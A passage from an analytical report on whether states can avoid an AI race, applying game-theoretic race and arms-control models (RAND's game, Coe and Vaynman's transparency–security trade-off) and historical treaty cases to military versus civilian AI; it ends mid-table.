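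c + [p / (1 − p)] × (C − D) > (1 − p) × g + p × (F − D)

The left side is what a cheater loses. The cheater brings on the harm c and misses the extra benefits of mutual restraint in every round until AGI arrives. The right side is what the cheater gains before its rival can respond. If AGI arrives in the round in which it cheats, it has a better chance of winning. Otherwise, it gets one round of the benefits of racing alone.

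If ordinary progress is worth the same whatever the states do, the condition simplifies to c > (1 − p)g. In the prisoner's dilemma from the table, g = 16 and c = 10. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any given round, cheating brings an expected advantage of only 1.6 and a harm of 10, so the states can cooperate even though they would both race in a single round. A cheater gets ahead only if AGI arrives before its rival reacts, but it suffers the harm whenever AGI arrives, because both states race once the rival reacts.

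If there is a 90 percent chance that AGI arrives in the current round, the expected advantage is 14.4 and the agreement fails. Brenn can punish Aldmark only in a later round, and there probably won't be one. The report keeps this probability, p, the same in every round, but AGI might become more likely as the technology improves. An agreement that held for years could then collapse near the end, and states that expected the collapse would have less reason to hold back now.

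A known final round can prevent cooperation from the start. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, neither side can punish the other for racing in the last round, so both race. Since both will race in the last round whatever happens before it, neither has a reason to hold back in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The length of a round also matters, because a round is in effect the time a state needs to notice that its rival has cheated and respond. Slower detection makes the round longer, which gives the race more time to end before any punishment begins.

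### Does it help to know how close the race is?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that knowing more about rivals could make a race more dangerous. In its model, each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of caution from 0 to 1. The team with the highest skill minus caution builds AI first, and the probability that the AI is safe equals that team's level of caution. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If the teams are bitter enemies, they also value a rival's success at 0.

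Suppose there are two such enemies, and each team's skill can be anywhere from 0 to 2. According to the model's formulas, if neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, both take full precautions and there is no disaster. The chance of disaster is about 33 percent if each team knows only its own skill, and about 42 percent if both know both skills. Teams that know they are nearly equal in skill cut their precautions to stay ahead. Without any information about skill, a team can't tell whether cutting precautions would make a difference, and it usually wouldn't.

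More rivals usually increase the danger. With five teams that know nothing, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 60 percent. Reducing enmity always helps. If skill ranges only from 0 to 1, two bitter enemies that know nothing have a 50 percent chance of disaster, and halving their enmity reduces that to zero.

These teams set their caution once, so they cannot react to what they learn about each other's behavior. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that observe each other and can change speed at any time. Each firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Safety research also advances, but more slowly than AI can at full speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can avoid this risk by "pacing", which means developing AI no faster than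 safety research advances.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. The outcome depends on the risk of racing, which they convert into an equivalent constant rate of disaster. If that rate is below 0.5, firms that start level cannot sustain joint pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, either pacing or racing can persist, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Above 1, pacing can persist but constant racing cannot, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

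Pacing works here largely because a firm that slows down can speed up again when it sees its rival accelerate. Fudenberg and Koh also model firms that can hide new systems until they deploy them, which lets a cheater build a lead before its rival finds out. If the risk is low, joint pacing fails however short the delay in detection. At middling levels of risk, it can survive delays up to some limit, and if the risk is high enough, it can survive any delay.

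Knowing whether the other side is holding back can make restraint possible, but the inspection that reveals this may also reveal how close the race is, and knowing that can make the race worse.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but they model companies that care only about profits. A company that falls behind loses customers but can try to catch up, whereas a state might fear losing a war before it could.

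Trust matters even when rivals can see each other well. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies firms that can stop for good but suspect that their rival may be a "crazy type" that never will. When each firm is fairly sure that the other is rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the odds that a rival is rational, so doubling those odds would cut the chance to about a quarter.

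### When states differ

RAND's game gives both states the same payoffs and odds. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead models a race to superintelligence in which one state can be ahead. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and wins has none. The harm from a catastrophe can exceed the value of a safe win. Armstrong and colleagues did not allow this, so the teams in their model had less reason to be careful.

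Suppose two states are level, the loser gets nothing, and both are fairly sure how much skill it takes to win. The model's formulas imply that each will pause if the other does once the loss from a catastrophe is about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. The loss must be about 8.9 times as high before each will pause even if its rival races. Between these two thresholds, the states are in a coordination game, where each does best by matching the other's choice.

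In this model, the result changes if one state is far ahead, with a 95 percent chance of winning when both move at the same pace. The leader will then pause whatever its rival does and however little harm a catastrophe would do. The state behind is harder to persuade, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 5 percent to about 19 percent. It will pause only if a catastrophe would be at least 3.9 times as bad as a safe win is good.

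Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each state's own interest. In their model, however, a state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them eventually gets a safe superintelligence. The leader would give up more under a moratorium that kept every state from superintelligence indefinitely. They also argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more damaging, citing open letters, opinion polls and the new AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that concern is growing, but it doesn't show how any government would weigh a catastrophe against a victory.

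States may also disagree about the danger. Suppose that in RAND's game, Aldmark thinks the harm would be 25 and Brenn thinks it would be 10. Brenn will race whatever Aldmark does. Aldmark knows this, so it races too. The less worried state decides the outcome, and Aldmark can change it only by convincing Brenn that the harm would be greater or by changing Brenn's payoffs.

A state that trusts its own AGI more than its rival's may race harder as the potential harm from a catastrophe grows. Suppose Aldmark thinks its own AGI has a 60 percent chance of being safe and Brenn's has a 50 percent chance. In Tan's model, this belief adds 10 to Aldmark's gain from going first if a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, and 20 if it would mean a loss of 200. Tan calls this added gain the saviour premium. If Brenn has the same faith in its own engineers, both states will hurry because each thinks its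 own AGI is more likely to be safe.

Another assumption is that each state cares only about its own payoff. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma because states value relative gains, meaning gains measured against a rival's. In RAND's game, even a small concern for relative gains can defeat restraint. Suppose that in the coordination game where c is 25, Aldmark subtracts a quarter of Brenn's payoff from its own. Mutual restraint is then worth 60 − 15 = 45 to Aldmark, and racing alone is worth 51 − 4.75 = 46.25. If Brenn weighs payoffs the same way, they are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Harm to both sides deters them less because each counts part of the other's loss as its own gain.

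The second mover's payoff also depends on what the winner would do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a rival that doesn't know whether the leader would use a decisive advantage against it. In RAND's terms, Brenn doesn't know B. If Aldmark could show convincingly that it would leave Brenn alone, Brenn would expect a higher B and have less reason to race. That is hard to show in advance, since Aldmark could easily make a promise it didn't intend to keep.

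### How people chose in RAND's exercises

RAND exercises give some idea of how people weigh a possible lead against restraint in practice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario from the "Day After AGI" series. Participants advised the US president in a simulated meeting led by a National Security Advisor. They first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to develop AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it considered AGI and asked the government for support.

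Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Participants' beliefs about that advantage also affected how seriously they considered steps that could help American AI but destabilize relations with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American work or countering China's, while those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the lead to reach an understanding with China.

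This fits the models, in which a larger g or a smaller c favors racing. But it is weak evidence that the belief caused the choice, because RAND did not assign beliefs at random. Someone who already distrusted China might have been more likely both to believe in a decisive lead and to choose an aggressive response. Only the American side made decisions, so the exercises could not show whether Chinese officials would have reciprocated restraint. Girven, writing about the series for RAND's project on the geopolitics of AGI, describes its aim as preparedness rather than prediction.

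The participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give a lasting advantage. Governments will act on what they believe about A and B, so an exaggerated estimate of a lead can start a race just as a real lead can. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise think the expectation of an overwhelming and enduring advantage would drive an all-out race.

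### More than one finish line

RAND's game assumes that the race ends when one state develops AGI and the payoffs arrive. This is the assumption that fits military AI worst, because armed forces compete over many systems at once, and a state that is behind in drone guidance this year may be ahead the next. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that following may sometimes be better than leading. In that case, B would exceed A, g would be negative, and neither state would want to race.

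Threats of punishment work better when the race has no finish line. Aldmark cannot escape retaliation by fielding one new drone, because Brenn can still respond with its own. This resembles a repeated game in which p, the chance of another round, is close to 1. Cooperation is possible in such a game even if each side would cheat in a single round. Without a finish line, an agreement also doesn't have to settle who will dominate the future.

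But the shared harm may be smaller as well. In these models, states hold back for fear of a disaster that would strike both of them, whereas a drone that picks the wrong target mostly harms the people near it. If Aldmark expects a gain of 2 from fielding such drones early and a harm of 1, it faces the same temptation as a state that expects 16 and 10. A small lead can defeat restraint if the harm to the state seeking it is even smaller. The balance may therefore differ between civilian and military uses of the same technology.

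## Can an agreement survive a strong temptation to cheat?

In RAND's repeated game, an agreement can hold if each state notices cheating and responds in time. A state that doubts it would notice can ask to inspect its rival, but the game leaves out the risk that inspectors could learn something that helps their side defeat the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control. If they are right, a large first-mover advantage does not by itself rule out an agreement, but it makes closer monitoring necessary, and states may refuse that.

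Coe and Vaynman ask why two rivals don't simply agree on the settlement that an arms race would lead to and save the money. States arm partly to get more of what they want in disputes, and the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. The usual explanation for the lack of such agreements is fear of secret cheating, but this doesn't explain why states so rarely open their factories and bases to prove that they aren't cheating.

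### A model of secret arming

In the model, one state, Brenn, might arm, and another, Aldmark, tries to find out whether it is arming. They also have a dispute, say over fishing waters. In each period, Aldmark either offers Brenn a share of the waters or takes a costly step against it, such as war, sanctions or a military build-up of its own. If Brenn accepts the offer, it can still try to arm in secret. If it succeeds, it reveals its new strength at once so that it can demand more. Aldmark may also detect an attempt before it succeeds.

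Without a deal, Brenn tries to arm, and Aldmark either tolerates this or acts against it. Under a deal, Aldmark gives Brenn a larger share of the waters as long as it doesn't see Brenn arming. If it catches Brenn arming, the deal ends. This concession, which RAND's game doesn't include, reduces Brenn's temptation to cheat.

Six quantities determine whether a deal can work without inspections:

- δ is the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period.
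- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period.
- k is what Brenn spends on arming in one period.
- τ is the chance that Aldmark detects an attempt that has not succeeded.
- G is the gain from successful cheating, or how much better off Brenn is once armed than if Aldmark catches and punishes it.
- S is the surplus from the deal, or what the two states save by avoiding the arms race or war they would otherwise have.

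A deal is possible if

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the most Brenn can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain, minus the cost. Aldmark can offer Brenn at most the whole surplus, S, as a reward for keeping the deal. Brenn loses that reward if its attempt succeeds and becomes public, or if the attempt fails and Aldmark detects it.

For example, let δ = 0.95, λ = 0.2, k = 0.5 and S = 2. The left side is then 0.38 + 1.52τ. If G is 8, the right side is 0.19 × 8 − 0.5 = 1.02, so τ must be at least 0.64/1.52, or about 0.42. The table gives the result for three sizes of gain. The other values are held fixed for illustration, though in practice a more powerful weapon would probably also change the cost of the arms race.

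| Gain from successful cheating (G) | Expected gain minus cost | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.02 | about 42 percent |
| 11 | 1.59 | about 80 percent |

When the gain is 4, Brenn would still arm without a deal. But the deal holds even if Aldmark never detects a failed attempt, because a successful attempt would also end Brenn's reward, and the gain is too small to make up for that loss.

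### Why a large gain need not prevent a deal

In this example, even certain detection can't sustain the agreement if the gain from cheating is above about 12.6. This limit exists because Brenn has a 20 percent chance of finishing its weapon within one period, before Aldmark can react. Coe and Vaynman assume that periods are short, so little arming can happen before a response. If each period were a tenth as long, with λ = 0.02, k = 0.05 and δ = 0.995, the limit would be just over 100.

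In the model, when periods are short enough, some deal would be possible however great the temptation to cheat, provided monitoring revealed only whether Brenn was complying. Suppose Brenn could quickly build a decisive weapon and Aldmark could respond only slowly. Under a deal with perfect monitoring, Aldmark would see any cheating at once and respond as fast as it would have without the deal. Cheating would therefore give Brenn no greater military advantage than arming without a deal. While the deal lasts, both states save the cost of arming and responding. Brenn gets a better settlement because it could have armed, without having to build the weapon.

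In this model, a large advantage prevents an agreement because of the monitoring it would require. Coe and Vaynman get similar results from a version in which both states can arm and each can inspect the other.

### What else inspectors learn

Aldmark can learn something about Brenn's weapons from satellites, spies and intercepted messages, without Brenn's consent. If that is enough to deter cheating, the two states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise Brenn has to let inspectors in, and an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles may also see where its air defenses are weak. If Aldmark learned enough, it could do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. Brenn will therefore limit the monitoring it accepts. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

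Suppose Aldmark's satellites and spies would catch 30 percent of attempts to cheat, and Brenn will not accept inspections that would raise this above 60 percent. If the gain from cheating is 8, Aldmark needs to catch about 42 percent, so some level of inspection would satisfy both states. If the gain is 11, Aldmark needs to catch about 80 percent, and no level would.

The trade-off is worse for weapons that are small, quick to make or hard to tell from civilian goods, because inspectors must look in more places, and when a state keeps other secrets in those places. A ban on producing material for nuclear bombs, for example, requires inspecting a few large plants, but a ban on turning that material into bombs could require inspecting many military bases, where a government could pass off the work as ordinary explosives testing. A treaty also needs less monitoring if it lets a state keep a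 hundred nuclear weapons rather than none, because one hidden weapon makes less difference.

Better technology can make the trade-off milder or more severe. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman argues that new tools help if they let a state observe more from outside its rival's borders, or if the inspected state can confirm that they collect only what the treaty allows. But some of the information needed to verify a treaty is dangerous in itself. If Brenn tells Aldmark where all its bases are so that Aldmark can inspect them, Aldmark can also use the locations to plan an attack.

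### What stopped past agreements

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Spies and reporters could follow battleship construction, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Air forces were harder to monitor because factories that built civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and conscription let countries expand their armies quickly. Inspections could have helped with both problems. Allied officials had closely supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and both Britain and France thought this had worked.

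Britain did not want such inspections at home. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some British stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Ministers feared that if France found out, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. France insisted on inspections because it wanted to be sure Germany stayed weaker. American officials worried about what Japan might learn about the defenses of the Philippines. A ban on all motor vehicles would have avoided most of these problems, because spies could have checked compliance, but the powers would have had to give up civilian cars and trucks too.

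The Cold War offers a closer comparison, because the same two rivals negotiated over similar weapons twice. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defenses at existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. American officials privately disliked them too, because Soviet inspectors might learn about American warheads and the devices that helped those warheads get past defenses. SALT I, signed in 1972, limited missile forces without inspections, because satellites could by then reliably count silos and submarines. Satellites could not count the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers instead.

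Better satellites may be only part of the explanation. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that the Soviet Union also opposed the 1964 freeze because the freeze would have left it with fewer weapons than the United States. But that does not explain why the negotiators switched from missiles to launchers, a change that fits the argument about monitoring well.

The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles and required inspections. Many of the missiles sat on mobile launchers that could move at night and escape satellites. According to Coe and Vaynman, the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, stalled over an American plan for inspections "anytime, anywhere" at missile-related facilities. People nicknamed the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because Soviet inspectors could have asked to see even a Kellogg's cereal factory. The CIA recommended having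 no inspections, and American officials concluded that they could not accept the inspections they had proposed.

The second round, from 1985 to 1987, produced a narrower plan. Inspectors could visit certain sites and monitor the exits of one missile factory on each side. The Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage without opening the missile's canister. It showed whether a missile was an SS-20 but not how an SS-25 worked. Both sides took the danger to their secrets seriously, and the Soviets later complained that the scanner's images were a few centimeters larger than the treaty allowed. The United States accepted that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

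The articles that Coe and Vaynman cite about the American dispute over "anytime, anywhere" inspections come from 1987, well into the second round, so the dispute does little to explain why the first round failed. It is still evidence that the United States narrowed its demands shortly before the two sides reached a deal, as the theory would predict.

Soviet leaders also changed their minds about how much inspections would hurt them. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions were, which he called "all that shame". The political leaders overruled him. They had come to think that inspections would embarrass the military but not change the balance of power much. Soviet negotiators later offered to let inspectors inside missile factories, when the United States had asked only to station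 them at the gates.

Iraq is the clearest case of a state resisting inspectors without having banned weapons to hide. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programs also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspecting the palaces would have helped anyone trying to overthrow him, including the United States. The CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people planning a coup. American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

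A neutral inspector that reported only whether a state was complying could in principle avoid the trade-off. But the CIA infiltrated the inspections in Iraq even though the inspectors worked for the United Nations.

The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But the cases are few, and they don't show how often the trade-off prevents agreements between smaller rivals.

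### Other explanations for the lack of agreements

Many scholars blame domestic politics. *Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control* (2018), for example, argues that dovish presidents lack credibility when they propose arms reductions, but can make up for this by winning the support of well-informed legislators. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves disagree mainly about how likely cheating is and how much damage it would do. If inspections revealed no secrets, doves could agree to all the inspections hawks wanted.

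Better monitoring is a good reply to hawks who sincerely worry about cheating, but not to those who would oppose any treaty. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how opponents of a nuclear test ban used a real technical problem. The Soviet Union could have muffled an underground test by exploding the bomb in a large cavity. Nobody knew how practical this was, and opponents chose the assumptions that made it look easiest. In early 1963 Washington wanted seven inspections a year and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three, but neither number came from a technical calculation. If a treaty's opponents can always ask for more certainty, better monitoring may not satisfy them.

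Another explanation is that governments want superiority and see arms control as a way to lose it. Coe and Vaynman answer that such a government should still want a treaty that preserves its lead without the expense of a race. But a weaker rival has to accept that treaty, and the two may disagree about how to share the savings. In the model, this never prevents a deal, because Aldmark makes an offer that Brenn can only accept or reject, and both know what a deal is worth to the other. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that real governments hold out for better terms. They may also avoid looking eager in case the other side demands concessions in an unrelated dispute.

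Weisiger also argues that governments must want a deal before monitoring matters, and that today's leaders do not see failure to reach one as harmful enough. The end of New START partly supports this. The online journal Just Security reported that the treaty expired in February 2026, after Russia had suspended inspections and data exchanges. The two countries had already agreed on how to conduct inspections, so designing them was not the obstacle. But worse relations may have made each side more afraid of what the other would learn.

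A very large lead raises the same problem. Daley notes that a state expecting a lasting and decisive advantage from AI would have little reason to join an agreement that warned its rivals. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a rival could offer that state enough to hold back, because conflict wastes resources the two could otherwise share. But it is hard to see what a rival could offer a state that expected to be able to take everything later.

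The oldest explanation for why arms control fails is the distrust behind the security dilemma. Coe and Vaynman reply that, with enough monitoring, a state would not need to trust its rival, because it would detect and respond to any cheating at once. But inspections are rarely that good. Those under the INF Treaty, for example, left room for violations. A state that accepts imperfect inspections still has to judge how badly its rival wants to cheat.

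### Why uncertainty can help

In the 2019 model, both states know exactly how tempting it is to cheat. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman, 2026) drops that assumption. It covers about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that such agreements become more likely when political upheaval in one state makes its rivals less sure what it wants. New leaders, reshuffled cabinets and public unrest can all have this effect.

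Suppose Aldmark is 90 percent sure that Brenn would cheat on any deal, so it won't negotiate. Then Brenn gets a new leader, and Aldmark lowers its estimate to 50 percent. Aldmark still doesn't trust Brenn, but an agreement might work, so it is willing to try one if the inspections are thorough. Vaynman calls this path "risking".

The same uncertainty can lead friendlier states to seek a written agreement. If Aldmark was 90 percent sure that Brenn would hold back, it might have relied on an informal understanding. After a change of leaders, it might want a written agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. Vaynman calls this "hedging".

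The INF Treaty is the main example of risking, because neither side had established that the other was trustworthy. In September 1987, three months before the signing, President Reagan's advisers met with him in Miami and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had similar questions about Reagan, who had been weakened by the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections.

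The argument also has statistical support. Vaynman (2014), a dissertation with the same title as the book, used data on agreements from 1816 to 2007 and found that leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after accounting for other influences. But this evidence only covers when states sign agreements, and a government that changed enough to sign one could change again and abandon it.

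The book suggests that a government that refuses to negotiate over military AI may later change its mind, even if the technology stays the same. But uncertainty does not reduce how much inspections reveal, so a government that becomes willing to take a risk still needs monitoring that both sides can accept.

### Fast, secret software

Coe and Vaynman observe that warships should be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons with a similar effect, because warships are large and look different from civilian ships. Suppose Brenn might secretly develop software that lets a few officers command thousands of drones. Each quantity in the model could change:

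- The chance of success per period, λ, would rise if Brenn could write and test the software quickly.
- The cost, k, would fall if Brenn could adapt a model that already existed.
- The surplus, S, could fall because a cheap arms race leaves less to save, unless the race also made accidents or war more likely.
- The gain, G, would be large if the software were decisive, but small if Aldmark could copy it within months.
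- The chance of detection without inspections, τ, would fall because satellites can't see what a program does.
- Patience would not change, but slow detection would make each period longer, as in RAND's game, which would lower δ and raise λ.

The next table starts from the earlier example, in which the gain is 8 and Aldmark needs a 42 percent chance of detection. The new values are also illustrative.

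| Change from the example | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| Success per period rises from 0.2 to 0.3 | 91 percent |
| Cost falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | 68 percent |
| Surplus falls from 2 to 1.5 | 64 percent |
| Gain falls from 8 to 5 | 5 percent |
| All four changes together | 90 percent |

A shorter lead alone helps a great deal, but fast and cheap development can cancel most of that benefit. If the gain stays at 8 while the other three values change, even guaranteed detection is not enough to deter cheating.

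Inspections of software could also reveal more than inspections of missiles. To check what Brenn's drone program does, Aldmark might need to examine its code or test it, and could then learn how to fool the program. In the model, Brenn can undo this exposure by shutting the inspectors out. In practice, Brenn could fix some of the weaknesses, but Aldmark would keep what it had learned. Daley adds that a state has to consider what a rival's future AI might work out from data the state hands over today. Even summary records of chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments.

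AI could therefore improve monitoring and still make agreement harder. Daley describes a feedback loop in which a state that fears spying releases less data. Its rival then becomes less certain, and the rival's hawks have a reason to demand more access. More access increases the fear of spying.

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) goes further and calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. That criticism is strongest for programs like the one in the example, which a small team could adapt on ordinary computers. It is weaker for training the largest models, which takes thousands of advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and a data center visible to satellites.

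Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a certain size. Inspectors would have to find an undeclared run while it was still going on. Once Brenn has trained and copied a model, Aldmark can still discover the cheating, but too late to prevent it. Better algorithms could also let Brenn train an equally capable model below the limit without breaking the agreement.

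## How does military AI differ from civilian AI?

A limit on the largest training runs would apply mostly to companies, which train those models for civilian customers. Governments might prefer to limit only military uses of AI. But a state usually has more to lose if a rival leads in military AI than in civilian AI, so it is more tempted to cheat on a military limit. Cheating is also easier to hide than it is with most weapons, because armed forces and companies often use the same models and chips.

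### What a state gains from its rival's AI

If Brenn's hospitals use AI to find tumors earlier, Aldmark can buy the software or copy the method. But AI that helps Brenn's artillery find targets earlier gives Aldmark no benefit and puts its troops in more danger. In RAND's race game, this difference affects B, the payoff to the state that gets AI second.

Suppose A = 100, x = 0.3 and c = 10 for both kinds of AI, while B is 70 for civilian AI and 20 for military AI. The advantage from racing, g = (0.5 − x)(A − B), is then 6 for civilian AI and 16 for military AI.

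| Choices | Civilian AI (B = 70) | Military AI (B = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 85 each | 60 each |
| Aldmark races, Brenn holds back | Aldmark 81, Brenn 69 | Aldmark 66, Brenn 34 |
| Both race | 75 each | 50 each |

Aldmark does worse by racing against a careful rival in civilian AI, so restraint can hold, but it does better by racing in military AI, so restraint fails in a single round. With the other values fixed, the switch between these outcomes comes at B = 50. Even in civilian AI, each state would hold back only if it were more than 60 percent sure that the other would too. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured A or B for either kind of AI.

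### Relative gains

Restraint is even harder if states care about how much they gain relative to their rivals. In international relations theory, realists expect states to care mostly about these relative gains, while liberals expect them to care mostly about absolute gains, which count only what a state itself receives.

Suppose each state subtracts a fraction w of its rival's payoff from its own. If Aldmark races to develop civilian AI while Brenn holds back, Aldmark's own payoff falls by 4 but Brenn's falls by 16. Aldmark therefore prefers to race if 16w is more than 4, or in other words if w is above 0.25. When c is greater than g, racing against a careful rival pays if

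w > (c − g) / (c + g)

A moderate concern for relative gains could therefore defeat restraint even in civilian AI, so it matters what makes w large or small. Powell (1991) argued in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* that states' concern for relative gains depends on the constraints they face. If the expected losses from fighting are small enough to make war a real option, a rival can use its larger gains to win a war. If the expected losses are too large for anyone to start a war, the same gains are much less threatening. An overview by E-IR, an international relations website, likewise describes the prospects for cooperation as bleak when losses from fighting would be small and better when they would be large.

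*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post for politics students, adds that some gains are inherently relative. If two states divide a piece of territory, one can get more only if the other gets less. States often use armed forces to settle such disputes, which helps explain why a rival's better targeting is so unwelcome, unlike better tumor detection, which does not help Brenn take territory from Aldmark.

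Powell's argument implies that military AI could make states more concerned about relative gains, as well as lower B. If drones let Brenn attack without risking many soldiers, war does Brenn less harm, and Aldmark has more reason to worry about any advantage Brenn gets. This effect should be weaker between states with nuclear weapons, because a major war could ruin both, whatever software they had.

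In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) found that relative gains matter much less when more than two states compete. For example, a research agreement might give two rival states, Aldmark and Brenn, gains of 4 and 6. If they are the only two states and Aldmark cares only about the gap between them, it will refuse because it would fall 2 behind. If there is also a third rival state, Corvey, which is outside the agreement and gains nothing, Aldmark would still fall 2 behind Brenn but would move 4 ahead of Corvey. Aldmark will then sign if it gives both gaps equal weight.

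Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the states were not in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. The same is true in the race game when the shared harm is large. With g = 16 and c = 100, w would have to exceed about 0.72 to defeat restraint. But when g and c are close, a small concern for relative gains is enough to defeat it.

Joseph Grieco, a realist, disputed both sets of results in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). He thought Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and that Powell had left out other reasons why states care about relative gains. Snidal replied with a further proof, which did not use the assumptions Grieco had objected to, that the relative-gains problem shrinks as the number of states grows.

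Snidal's result is less reassuring for the most advanced AI, where the United States and China are far ahead of most other countries. He acknowledged that relative gains could still affect cooperation when a few states dominate. Relative gains may be less of an obstacle to an agreement on cheap drones, which many countries can build.

### Who holds the technology, and who may look at it

Private companies lead the development of AI and want customers to know how good their models are. They often publish test results and let outsiders run tests. For example, an American company let the UK government's AI Security Institute test a dangerous version of its product, GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off.

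Britain and the United States are allies, so this case is little evidence of how rivals would cooperate. But the institute also tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, without needing China's permission, because anyone can download it.

No armed force is known to have offered a rival similar access to its targeting software, and military testing usually stays within one country. According to a note in Perry World House's collection of essays, Anthropic announced in 2024 that it had deployed a model in a Top Secret environment so that the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons could evaluate the model's risks. Foreign inspectors had no part in that evaluation.

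Openness about civilian AI does not necessarily make military AI easier to see. Brenn's companies might publish everything about a crop-inspection drone while Brenn's army secretly adapts the same software for reconnaissance. Aldmark would know what Brenn's engineers could do without knowing that the army had adapted the software.

### How the law leaves defense out

Two of the main European laws on AI exclude military uses. One of them, the European Union's AI Act of 2024, does not apply to systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private company. It also excludes systems not sold or put into service in the EU if their output is used there exclusively for those purposes.

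The word "exclusively" matters because the exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not its technology. According to the Act's preamble, a developer that sells one system for both military and civilian purposes must follow the Act. The Act also applies if police start using a system that an army had used.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, excludes matters relating to national defense. Under a separate exception, states do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights obligations.

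The Council of Europe's 1949 statute already excluded national defense from its work, and the EU's treaties leave national security to member states, so the exclusion of military systems from their AI rules does not show that governments tried to agree on military AI and failed. The AI Act's preamble also calls public international law a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. Still, the regulators and testing rules that Europe is setting up for civilian AI have no authority over purely military systems.

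### Telling military uses from civilian ones

A law can sort systems by purpose because regulators can question the owner and demand records, which a rival state usually can't do. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how much this matters for arms control. Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so civilian uses alone cannot explain why states have limited some weapons and not others. The paper instead compares technologies on two dimensions.

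Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical properties, how people develop it, where and how they deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from civilian to military use. A battleship, for example, has heavy guns and armor that a cargo ship lacks, and converting the cargo ship would take a long time. A microscopic organism in a laboratory, however, might be used for medicine or for weapons. When distinguishability is low, a state must monitor others more closely to detect cheating.

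Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to be high when the technology suits many tasks and each extra unit is cheap. When integration is high, inspectors can learn about much more than the weapon the agreement covers, which makes the transparency–security trade-off worse. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's tanks and aircraft, but those at a drone factory might learn how the country would build all its other drones in a war and take home commercial secrets.

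The two dimensions give four categories:

| Technology | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Few obstacles to an agreement |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Nuclear technology | Agreements possible, usually with intrusive inspections |
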